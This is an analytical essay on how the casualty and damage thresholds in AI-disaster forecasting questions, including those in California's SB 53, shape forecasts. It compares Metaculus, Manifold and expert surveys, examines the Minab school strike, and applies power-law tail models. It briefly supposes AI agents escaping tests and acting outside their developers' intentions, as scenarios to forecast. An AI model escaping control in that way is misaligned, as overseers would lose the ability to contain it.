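The study didn't test a threshold of 50 casualties, but its methods are relevant to whether to use one. The question writers adjusted thresholds when a yes or a no seemed almost certain, which a writer who commits to a legal figure can't do. The superforecasters' most informative question was about AI unintentionally killing more than a million people, followed by a response that experts judge ineffective. They thought this only 6% likely, but it would have changed their minds so much that the question scored 6.3% of the maximum for informativeness. The most informative of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

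A question with a threshold the size of SB 53's could do reasonably well on this measure. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction risk at 0.25% and thinks an event with more than 50 casualties is 60% likely by 2050. If such an event would raise her estimate only to 0.30%, the question scores about 0.45% of the maximum. Most of that score comes from the possibility that the question resolves no, which would lower her estimate to 0.175%. A legal figure is therefore most likely to produce an uninformative no when the deadline is near and everybody already expects a no.

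All these scores measure what someone would learn about extinction, but a state emergency office may care more about other outcomes. It could instead make an SB 53-sized event the ultimate question and ask which smaller events would change the forecast. An agent's escape from a test, with no casualties, might be one of the most informative.

Nobody yet knows whether forecasters would change their minds as much as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying them again when the questions start to resolve in 2030. The usefulness of forecasting in general is also disputed. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the institute's chief executive responds to a critic of its funding, agrees that people should question the value of this spending, and promises a fuller account of the institute's impact.

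### People who care about other sizes

A threshold of 50 casualties may be too low to matter much to somebody worried about extinction. The experts in the conditional-trees study, who put the risk of extinction at about 17% on average, learned most from a question with no casualty count. It asked whether, by 2070, the world would still lack an advanced AI system that passes tests of both ability and alignment (reliably doing what its developers intend).

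The same figure is too high for somebody worried about everyday harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm. Such a breach could fall short of both of SB 53's figures.

They wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, covering matters such as severity, spread across borders and near misses. They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, using the law as it stood in April 2026, and classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". This tested their own criteria, not SB 53. Their criticism of SB 53 comes from reading the law, so the results don't show how many of the ten incidents it would have missed.

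Two of the incidents were difficult to assess because the harm was spread over so many people. In one, users of the Grok image generator made sexualised pictures of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. In the other, OpenAI disclosed that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Neither incident reached Level 4 on a five-level severity scale in any single category of harm. They qualified for escalation only because the criteria allowed assessors to judge related cases as a group. Escalation requires Level 4, and it isn't clear how the groups met that requirement. The assessors may have relied on their own judgement.

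Gomez and colleagues prefer graduated criteria like those in the European Union's rules for financial companies, which consider the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption, the countries involved and the cost. For continuing harms, they propose raising an alarm when the rate rises abnormally above a baseline. A question writer could use this approach to ask whether the share of chatbot users showing signs of psychosis will double by 2030. She would first need an agreed definition and regular data, and developers currently hold most of the data.

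A high threshold is a bigger problem in a reporting law than in a forecast, because the government may never hear of smaller incidents that companies don't have to report. If forecasters find SB 53's threshold too high, they can add a second question about a single death, or about an AI escaping without hurting anyone, and keep the original question for officials who use the legal figure.

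## Do shared legal figures make forecasts comparable across platforms?

Forecasters often use each other's numbers. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters who estimated the risks of several kinds of disaster, put the risk from biological weapons at 2.2%. A comment beside the estimate mentions a Metaculus forecast of about 0.5%, but that forecast was for a biological catastrophe that caused hundreds of millions of deaths a year, whether or not it involved weapons. The two groups may have disagreed by a factor of four, or they may have agreed and answered different questions.

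If both groups had used the same death toll, a reader could at least rule out the size of the disaster as the reason their forecasts differ. SB 53's figures of "more than 50 people" or $1 billion could serve as a shared threshold for AI disasters if question writers adopted them. So far they have used many different figures.

### The thresholds in use

Metaculus question 7814, from 2021, is about whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. The AI system has to behave unexpectedly, so the question excludes attacks that somebody ordered and disasters that people caused through negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. In January 2025, the median forecast from 136 people was 80%, with a range of 67% to 85%.

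A companion question on Metaculus raises the figures to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion and keeps the rest of the wording, but it has attracted far fewer forecasters. In December 2024, its 37 forecasters had a median of 25%, with a range of 8% to 60%. By autumn 2025, it had 41 forecasters and a median of 40%, while question 7814 was still at 80%. In a group this small, a few new or revised forecasts can move the median substantially.

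The Manifold market that counts each death as $10 million uses almost the same figures as question 7814, $1 billion of losses or 100 lives. The damage must come from a single event that would not have happened without the AI, and the AI has to be advanced, so an ordinary software bug doesn't qualify. The creator later ruled that a disaster still counts if a human tells an AI to cause it but leaves the planning to the AI, whereas Metaculus would exclude such a disaster. As of late October 2025, Manifold traders gave a 25% chance of a qualifying event by the end of 2026 and a 71% chance by the end of 2030.

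Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* uses a much lower damage figure, $100 million, and has no casualty figure. It covers only 2026 and excludes human misuse.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked for a probability distribution rather than a yes or no. In a copy of his question on Manifold, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI*, only three people had traded, spreading their probability over bands of harm within a three-day period. They put 64% on the lowest band, which ends at 100 deaths or $100 million, and a total of 15% on at least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion. The bands don't line up with SB 53, whose casualty figure falls inside the lowest band while its damage figure falls on a much higher boundary. This makes comparison harder, though a distribution should make it easier.

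Surveys of experts have used bigger numbers. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study, also reported by the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks in late 2025. They estimated the chance that each risk would have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance at 10% or more if organizations and governments carry on as they are. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives the two highest probabilities as 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

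### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between May 19 and June 10, 2026, is the survey with the casualty figure closest to SB 53's. Respondents gave the probability of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

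The institute also asked when the event would happen, assuming that it does. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. They most often expected it to involve infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Fewer expected transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

The $100 billion figure comes from the institute's summary of the survey and is a hundred times SB 53's damage figure. A reader who remembers only the casualty figure of 50 could easily mistake the 62% for a forecast at the legal threshold. The casualty figures don't quite match either, since SB 53 also counts serious injuries.

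These pairs of figures differ widely when deaths are converted to dollars at Manifold's rate of $10 million per death. LEAP's 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, so its damage threshold is 200 times as high as its death threshold, and the question is mainly about deaths. In Metaculus question 7814, the two thresholds are equal. In the MIT study, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, so the $100 billion damage threshold is far easier to reach. A cyberattack that hurts nobody and causes $20 billion in damage would meet the damage threshold for question 7814 and Manifold's $1 billion market, but not for LEAP or the MIT study.

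| Question or survey | Deaths | Damage | Main scope conditions | Deadline | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, question 7814 | At least 100 | At least $1 billion in 2021 dollars | AI malfunction, without human negligence | Before 2032 | 80% (autumn 2025) |
| Metaculus, larger companion | At least 1,000 | At least $200 billion in 2021 dollars | AI malfunction, without human negligence | Before 2032 | 40% (autumn 2025) |
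| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | 100, at $10 million each | $1 billion | One event, directly due to an advanced AI | End of 2030 | 71% (October 2025) |
| Manifold, loss of control | None | Over $100 million | AI acts outside its developers' intentions; no misuse | End of 2026 | 25% (May 2026) |
| Manifold, Carlini's question | Bands from under 100 to over 100,000 | Bands from under $100 million to over $100 billion | AI the primary cause; three-day period | By 2027 | 15% for at least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion (undated) |
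| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9 | At least 50 | $100 billion | AI-driven event | End of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% (May–June 2026) |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, Delphi study | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | 24 risks, each with its own forecast; intangible harms count | 2030 | Up to 21.5% for a single risk (late 2025) |

None of these thresholds is attributed to a law. One market listed on Manifold does take its figure from a named bill. It is on whether AI will cause $500 million in damage by the end of 2026, conditional on SB 1047 becoming law. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so the condition failed. The question would still have worked with the $500 million threshold and no condition.

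Other markets name the later laws but concern only their political fate. One on Manifold is about whether Congress will override major parts of SB 53, and another, *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, was about how far that bill would get. No two platforms seem to have questions that use SB 53's figures, so the case for using them across platforms has to rest on questions that happen to share other figures.

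### When two platforms agree on the size

Metaculus question 7814 and Manifold's $1 billion market are the best pair for comparing forecasts across platforms. In autumn 2025, Metaculus was at 80% for an event before 2032, and Manifold, whose deadline was a year earlier, was at 71% for one by the end of 2030.

Manifold's forecast can be extended to cover the extra year. Its traders gave 62% by the end of 2029 and 71% by the end of 2030, which implies a chance of about 24% during 2030 if nothing had happened before then (9 points out of the remaining 38). The same chance in 2031 would add another 7 points, for a total of 78%, and the two platforms would be two points apart.

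This agreement is some evidence that the two crowds judge the risk similarly, because they gave nearly the same answer about events of nearly the same size despite having different rules and incentives. It could still be a coincidence. Manifold's question counts some disasters that humans order, which should raise its forecast, but it also requires an advanced AI, which should lower it. If these differences cancelled out, the crowds might disagree about the events that both questions cover.

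LEAP is much harder to compare with Metaculus. If experts see a 62% chance of the event by 2050, and a quarter of that chance comes by 2031, the chance by 2031 is about 16%, though multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate. Metaculus' 80% is five times as high, even though its question requires twice as many deaths and excludes misuse. The obvious explanation is that Metaculus forecasters expect a disaster costing between $1 billion and $100 billion. They may also be more pessimistic than the panel or define an AI malfunction more loosely. If LEAP had used a $1 billion threshold, a reader could have confirmed or ruled out the first explanation.

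Question writers who don't talk to each other can naturally settle on a figure from a statute, because anyone can look it up, its wording is fixed, and no platform has to persuade a rival to adopt its house style. But they may also settle on the same figures without a law. The draft of SB 53 that the California State Assembly analysed in July 2025 used casualty and damage figures of 100 and $1 billion, which Metaculus had been using since 2021. There is no sign that the legislators copied Metaculus, and both probably chose these figures because they are round numbers.

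Legislators lowered the figure from 100 to 50 in the final law, so a question writer can no longer match both the law and the existing forecasts. A writer who adopts 50 for comparability gives up a close match with the two most relevant public questions in return for a match with future questions that may never be written.

### What a shared figure leaves different

LEAP shows how much forecasts can depend on who makes them. Everyone in the survey answered about the same event in the same few weeks, but the medians ranged from 35% for the public to 70% for superforecasters. If two platforms adopted SB 53's threshold and reported 40% and 60%, the gap could be due entirely to differences between their users. Metaculus and Manifold users are probably more alike than superforecasters and the public, but neither group is a random sample of any larger population.

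Deadlines matter just as much as harm figures. Under LEAP's timing, the experts' forecast of 62% by 2050 corresponds to about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. A shared deadline would remove this difference as easily as a shared figure removes a difference in size, but SB 53 can't provide one because it sets no date by which the harm must occur.

The effect of scope conditions is harder to measure, but one resolved question gives some idea of its size. In May 2023, the Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) opened a question that would resolve yes if, before 2025, people widely blamed an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster in a G20 country that cost more than $1 billion. The community gave it a 1% chance, and it resolved no. At a constant risk, 1% over those 19 months would come to about 5% by the end of 2031. Question 7814 uses the same $1 billion threshold, and its forecast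 for that date was 80%. Better AI and different forecasters could explain part of the gap, but much of it must come from the 2023 question's narrower scope, which requires a cyberattack, damage to infrastructure, a G20 country and wide agreement about the cause.

Differences between two questions sometimes offset each other, so their prices match. In October 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 25% chance to an event causing $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2026. In May 2026, the loss-of-control market was also at 25% for that date. Its damage threshold is only $100 million, which should make a yes more likely, but it excludes misuse, doesn't count deaths, and had only seven months left. A reader who compared only the two prices might think that traders considered a $100 million accident no more likely than a $1 billion one.

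The same dollar figure can also refer to different kinds of loss. SB 53 counts damage to property, Metaculus counts economic damage, and Manifold's $1 billion market generally leaves out stock market swings. The loss-of-control market includes economic harm from market disruptions, and its description mentions a chatbot error that erased $100 billion in shareholder value within hours. If share prices counted as damage, that error alone could have met LEAP's damage figure without injuring anyone.

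LEAP and the MIT study both use a figure of $100 billion in damage, but their forecasts are still very hard to reconcile. Any event that meets the MIT study's threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage also meets LEAP's, which has the same damage figure but requires only 50 deaths. LEAP's forecast should therefore be at least as high. Yet its experts gave roughly 16% by 2031 for all causes combined, while the MIT study's experts gave 21.5% by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone.

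One reason is that the MIT study also counts intangible harms, such as a collapse of privacy, which may do no measurable damage. Another is that it reports mean probabilities. If five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is about 18%, so a few very worried people can raise the MIT mean far more than LEAP's median.

The MIT study also includes slow harms, such as rising unemployment, that don't come from a single event. Adding up harm over several years makes a dollar threshold much easier to reach. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. On that path, total losses from 2026 onwards would pass $100 billion during 2029. Only part of that would be due to AI, but a question with generous rules for attributing losses to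 AI could reach $100 billion without any disaster.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The strike is a good test because the total death toll is clearly above thresholds of 50 and 100. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gives more than 170, and Lawfare gives at least 175. These differences would matter only for a threshold that falls between the counts, such as 160.

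AI had some part in the campaign. Klare reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence data, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude was embedded in Maven, which suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to a Bloomberg investigation that EconoTimes cites, Maven recommended the school site.

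It is much less clear that AI caused the deaths. According to The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and a note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems didn't communicate. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

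Interpretations of the strike differ widely, as the headlines show. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter published six months later, is more careful in its text than in its title. It lists overreliance on AI alongside old satellite images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts.

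The table below shows whether the strike would probably meet each threshold, assuming every question was open that day. SB 53 has two rows, one for a question that uses only the law's numbers and one for a question that uses its whole definition.

| Question | Is the figure reached? | What the answer depends on | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, number alone | Yes | Whether AI materially contributed | Disputable |
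| SB 53, whole definition | Yes | Human oversight, and whether the strike was lawful | No |
| Metaculus, question 7814 | Yes | Whether the software malfunctioned or people were negligent | No |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | Yes; the children alone count as $1.2 billion | Whether the strike would have happened without AI | Disputable |
| Manifold, loss of control | No; deaths have no dollar value here | Nothing further | No |
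| Carlini's question | Yes, in the band from 100 to 500 deaths | Whether the AI or the person who approved the target was at fault | Counts as no harm by AI if a human approved it |
| LEAP Wave 9 | Yes | Whether the strike was "AI-driven" | Disputable |

Manifold's $1 billion market includes a military strike among its examples. It would count an AI-led strike that the operators didn't intend, if humans directing it manually would not have made the same mistake. The operators at Minab apparently meant to hit the site but didn't know it was a school. It is unclear whether they would have done the same without Maven. Lawfare cites a US strike in 2015, long before Claude existed, that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan, so human planners can make this kind of error. But without Maven, they might never have got through 1,000 targets in a day and might have skipped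 this one.

A serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight is the only one of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's full definition that could apply to Minab. If Petraeus is right, a human oversaw the decision, and the strike falls outside the definition. But human approval might mean little at 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, although many officers presumably shared the work.

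If a forecasting platform accepted that reply, it would then have to apply an exclusion. In AGORA's copy of the act, catastrophic risk doesn't include risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Lawfare expected the US government to call it some kind of tragic accident, as it had with earlier strikes. The act doesn't define "lawful" or specify whether international law counts, so a platform administrator with no legal training might have to judge whether the United States broke the laws of war before resolving the question.

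Even with a larger death toll, the Minab strike could have resolved similar questions differently. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* includes weapons and allows humans to share the responsibility, as long as an official report or a major news organization names AI as a primary cause. Its six traders put the probability at 73%. Manifold's *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident* has a lower threshold, 500 deaths, but excludes weaponized AI and any case where AI was only a contributing factor. If the strike had killed 1,200 people, it could have counted for the first question but not the second. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* would exclude a strike like this, whatever its death toll, if the operators knew about the risk and ignored it, as CNN's sources described.

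An official list of AI disasters would help, but the closest thing to one, the AI Incident Database, records claims about causes without ruling on them. It lists the strike as incident 1492 and names Maven and Claude as "alleged" systems. Manifold's loss-of-control market accepts the database as a source for resolution, so the market's creator would still have to decide whether an allegation is enough. The market that traders opened about the strike itself, Manifold's *Will the Minab school strike be attributed to an Iranian missile*, was about which country's weapon hit the school, not about AI.

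The LEAP survey took place about three months after the Minab strike. The experts' median forecast was 62%. It should have been close to 100% if they had thought that Minab counted and that the question covered past events, so most of them must have rejected at least one of those ideas. But they also named AI-assisted military systems as one of the more likely sources of a major harm event, so they can't have thought military uses were out of scope altogether. They may have wanted clearer evidence that AI was to blame.

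Copying SB 53's wording into questions on two platforms would not guarantee that they resolve the same way either. A Metaculus administrator might rely on the UN mission's findings while the creator of a Manifold market waited for the Pentagon's. Forecasters who knew this would give the two questions different probabilities, even if they agreed completely about what AI was going to do.

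## How much does the choice of cutoff change the forecast?

Suppose two questions about AI disasters have the same deadline, scope conditions and forecasters, but one has a threshold of 50 deaths and the other 100. The two forecasts should differ by the chance that the worst disaster before the deadline kills between 50 and 99 people. AI has caused too few disasters for anyone to calculate that chance from past cases, but a simple model from research on other disasters gives a rough estimate.

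### Halving the cutoff

The exceedance rate, r(x), is the expected number of events per year of size x or more. For many kinds of disaster, it falls with size roughly like this:

r(x) = r0 (x/x0)^(−a)

Here x0 is any convenient reference size, r0 is the rate at that size, and a is the tail exponent. Doubling the size divides the rate by 2^a. If a is 1, events with at least 100 deaths are half as common as events with at least 50. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, so very large events are more common relative to moderate ones.

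If events arrive independently and at a constant rate, the expected number in T years is r(x)T, and the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−r(x)T)

If events with at least 100 deaths happen at a rate of 0.02 a year, or once every 50 years on average, the expected number in ten years is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. If the cutoff is lowered to 50 deaths and a is 1, the rate doubles to 0.04 and the ten-year chance is 33%. If a is 1.4, the rate rises by a factor of 2^1.4, or 2.64, and the chance is 41%, so a forecaster would more than double her forecast even if her views about AI stayed the same.

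The shortcut formula 1 − (1 − p)^(2^a) converts a forecast p at one cutoff into a forecast at half that cutoff. With a at 1.4, a forecast of 2% becomes 5%, 50% becomes 84%, and 80% becomes 99%. Forecasts for unlikely events rise by nearly the full factor of 2^1.4, or 2.64, but only by a few percentage points. The increase in percentage points is largest for forecasts in the middle of the range.

### Exponents from terrorism and cyberattacks

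Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, fitted a power law to terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968. Their data included 10,878 attacks that killed or injured someone. Because a power law often describes only the largest events, they also estimated the size at which the pattern begins, which for deaths was 12. For the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people, the tail exponent was 1.38.

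The paper gives an exponent of 2.38, which is for events of exactly a given size. The exponent for events of that size or more is one lower, or 1.38. A question writer could easily put 2.38 into the formula by mistake and conclude that halving the cutoff multiplies the rate by 5.2 instead of 2.6.

For cyberattacks and software failures, the tail seems to be heavier. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and pick out those that belonged to a shared event. They found more than 150 events that hit at least two organizations. Their exponent is 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. (One of their equations has −1.74 where it should have −0.74, but the result is right.)

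However, that exponent is for the number of victims, weighted by year, not for dollars. The researchers used victims as a stand-in because insurance claims don't show the full economic loss. The exponent for dollars is the same if the loss grows in proportion to the number of victims. If large events cost less per victim, and the loss grows only as victims to the power of 0.8, the exponent for dollars is 0.74/0.8, or about 0.93. The number of victims is an imperfect stand-in, since the costliest of the four billion-dollar events in the data came third by number of victims.

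*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) did use dollars, but for the losses of individual companies. Only 3,792 of more than 132,000 recorded incidents had the details needed for the analysis. The exponents were typically below 0.5, which makes the tail so heavy that the average loss in the model is infinite. In practice, the average of past losses never stabilizes, because sooner or later a single new loss outweighs all the earlier ones.

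The table shows what each exponent would do to a ten-year forecast of 18% if a question writer halved the cutoff.

| Data | Measure of size | Tail exponent | Rate multiplies by | 18% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | Deaths | 1.38 | 2.6 | 41% |
| Terrorist attacks | Deaths and injuries | 1.48 | 2.8 | 43% |
| Wars | Casualties | About 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Cyber events with several victims | Victim organizations | 0.74 | 1.7 | 28% |
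| Cyber losses of single companies | Dollars | Typically below 0.5 | Less than 1.4 | Less than 25% |

Clauset and colleagues take the figure for wars from earlier research. They also mention earthquakes, floods and forest fires as examples of power laws, but researchers often measure those by physical size, such as the area burned, and exponents for physical size don't carry over to deaths or dollars.

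If these exponents apply here, changing the casualty figure affects the forecast more than changing the damage figure by the same proportion. Lowering the cutoff from 100 deaths to 50 would multiply the rate by about 2.6, while lowering it from $1 billion to the $500 million in SB 1047 would multiply the rate by about 1.7.

The model is more reliable for small changes in the cutoff like these than for large ones. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) estimated that the chance of at least one attack as large as September 11, 2001 since 1968 was between 11% and 35%. They removed that attack from the data and fitted several tail models to thousands of random resamples of the rest. Besides the power law, they tried two curves that eventually fall faster, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, and they couldn't tell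 from the data which was best. The choice of curve matters much less at 50 or 100 deaths, because both are well inside the range where terrorism has a long record.

Henderson and colleagues had the same trouble with extrapolation. They estimated that an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit data theft, the largest in their data, would happen about once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. They also expected an event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but they counted nine in the past 28 years. They note that most of the historical losses came before 2005 and that the number of victims doesn't correspond exactly to dollar losses.

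### Why AI disasters might not follow the curve

An exponent fitted to AI incidents would be better than one borrowed from terrorism, but there is little data to fit it to. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% of the autonomous-vehicle incidents it analysed were negligible or minor. Only three were "substantial", including one involving navigation with the Waze app during a wildfire.

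The exponent *a* could also change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that AI incidents per unit of usage seem to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident seem to be rising, as companies use AI for more consequential work. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody controls the extreme risks. In the model, *a* would then fall, and a forecaster who had estimated it from the small incidents of the early 2020s would underestimate the large ones.

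*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. It starts with a model much like the one above, in which catastrophes arrive at random and a loss is drawn for each. But an analyst can't write down the distribution of losses without knowing what could go wrong, and the paper argues that many AI harms are ones nobody has yet imagined. It suggests having one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

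Considering specific scenarios can give a very different answer about how much the cutoff matters. If the only plausible AI disaster is an airliner crash that kills all 150 people on board, thresholds of 50 and 100 deaths should get the same forecast. If the most likely disaster is the crash of a bus carrying 60 people, a threshold of 100 excludes it. A smooth curve is a reasonable assumption only when many kinds of disaster are possible and none is much more likely than the others.

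The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since thousands of companies may rely on the same model. One flaw could cause five disasters in a month, after which everyone fixes it. For a given average number of disasters, clustering lowers the chance of at least one, because more of them fall in the same few years.

Forecasters may expect a heavier tail than terrorism has. Around the start of 2025, the two Metaculus forecasts were 80% for at least 100 deaths and 25% for at least 1,000. If deaths decide both questions, these forecasts imply an exponent of about 0.75, which falls to about 0.5 when the second forecast is updated to its later value of 40%. That assumption is doubtful because either question could also resolve yes on damage.

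### Ten deaths and 45 serious injuries

Counting deaths instead of casualties can change a forecast more than raising the cutoff from 50 to 100. An explosion that kills 10 people and seriously injures 45 causes 55 casualties. That passes SB 53's casualty threshold but falls far short of 50 deaths.

The terrorism data gives an idea of how common such events are. Based on the curves Clauset and colleagues fitted, about 29 attacks in the period should have killed at least 100 people, 76 should have killed at least 50, and 436 should have killed or injured at least 50. Halving the death cutoff multiplies the expected number of attacks by 2.6, and counting injuries as well multiplies it by another 5.7. In the ten-year example, the forecast would rise from 18% for 100 killed to 41% for 50 killed and 95% for 50 killed or injured.

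The last figure is too high for SB 53, because the database includes every injury and the law covers only serious ones. If including serious injuries only doubled the rate, the forecast would be 65%. The right multiplier for AI depends on the type of disaster. Bombs tend to injure many more people than they kill, while plane crashes often leave few survivors. A failure in a hospital's dosing software could mainly injure patients or mainly kill them.

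Which events rank as largest depends on whether deaths or casualties are counted. In the same database, the September 11 attack on New York is the deadliest, with 2,749 deaths, but the 1998 Nairobi bombing has the most casualties, with more than 5,200. The database also lists September 11 as three events, one for each place. The crash at Shanksville killed 40 passengers and crew, so it would fall below a threshold of 50 deaths if counted alone, but the three events counted as a single incident would easily exceed it.

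### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 sets its threshold at either 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which implies an exchange rate of $20 million per casualty. The California State Assembly analysed an earlier draft that used 100 people, which implies $10 million each, the same value per death as in Manifold's $1 billion market. Halving the number of people doubled the implied value of a casualty, although there is no sign that legislators thought of it in those terms.

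This can be compared with US agencies' official figures for the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a large group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $13.2 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2023. The Environmental Protection Agency's standard figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11 million in 2023 dollars.

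At $13.2 million per death, about 76 deaths equal $1 billion. The draft figure of 100 casualties was therefore fairly close to the damage threshold if all the casualties died, and the enacted figure of 50 is easier to reach than the damage threshold. The gap is much wider for injuries. The Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as serious at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.4 million. An incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would then be valued at about $71 million, yet it would meet the same SB 53 threshold as more than $1 billion in property damage.

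Which half will decide the question depends on how often each kind of event happens, which this comparison doesn't measure. Suppose events with more than 50 casualties happen at a rate of 0.05 a year, events with more than $1 billion in damage happen at 0.2 a year, and no event meets both figures, so the rates add. The ten-year chance is then 39% for casualties alone, 86% for damage alone, and 92% for either. Raising the casualty figure back to 100, with an exponent of 1.4, would lower the combined forecast only to 89%. Halving the damage figure instead would raise it from 92% to 98%, even with the lower exponent of 0.74. The combined forecast is almost entirely about damage, so anyone who wants to know about casualties would learn very little from it.

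Past cyber events suggest that the damage threshold could well be met more often than the casualty threshold. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 22 cyber events since 1998 that each caused economic losses of at least $1 billion in 2025 dollars, or about 0.8 a year. If AI materially contributed to one in ten such events, the chance of at least one AI-related event in a decade would be about 55%. But the rate has fallen to about 0.4 a year since 2008, which would reduce the chance to 33%. Both estimates are probably too high for SB 53, because economic losses include lost business and the law counts only property damage.

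### When the estimate falls near the line

In June 2024, a cyberattack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealerships, left about half of US dealerships struggling to operate. Fox Business' *Car dealership losses from CDK software outage could soon reach $1 billion* reported an estimate from the consultancy Anderson Economic Group that dealers would lose $944 million if the problems continued into the weekend. The following Monday, the firm put the losses at $1.02 billion, according to Quartz. A forecasting question on whether a cyberattack would cost more than $1 billion would have resolved as no under the first estimate and yes under the second.

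Quartz notes that dealers would make up some of the lost sales once their systems were working again. If they recovered just 2% of the total in the second estimate, the loss would fall below $1 billion. Nobody could measure the loss that precisely, so the answer would depend on whether the resolution criteria specified gross or net losses, and on which estimate the administrator used.

Questions about larger events can be just as hard to resolve when experts disagree about the losses. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the analytics firm Parametrix put the damage to Fortune 500 companies at about $5.4 billion. Two estimates of insured losses were far lower, at $300 million to $1 billion and $400 million to $1.5 billion. Johansmeyer thought $5.4 billion was hard to reconcile with the insurers'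 figures and chose a rival estimate of $1.7 billion. A question about whether total losses exceeded $1 billion would resolve yes on either the $5.4 billion or the $1.7 billion estimate, but the same question about insured losses could resolve yes or no.

The forecast also depends on whether the threshold is "at least" or "more than" $1 billion. At face value, 22 of the 24 events in Johansmeyer's list caused losses of at least $1 billion, but five of them, including CDK, have a rounded figure of exactly $1 billion. Under SB 53's "more than", those five wouldn't count unless a more exact estimate put them above $1 billion. One of them is the Chernobyl computer virus of 1998. The only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and Johansmeyer chose $1 billion partly because it reached the billion-dollar mark. He describes the choice as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

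Under a power law, many events fall near any cutoff. If damage estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, it is unclear whether an event estimated at between $500 million and $2 billion passed a $1 billion cutoff. With an exponent of 0.74, that range contains about 64% of all events above $500 million. Deaths are usually easier to count. If a count is accurate to within 10%, the doubtful range around a cutoff of 50 deaths is 45 to 55. With an exponent of 1.38, that range contains about 24% of the events with at least 45 deaths.

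Errors in damage estimates don't cancel out. Smaller events are more common, so overestimates push more events above the threshold than underestimates push below it. If half of all estimates are double the true loss and the other half are half the true loss, the number of events that appear to exceed $1 billion is about 13% too high. A forecaster should therefore predict the published estimates, which may differ slightly from the actual damage.

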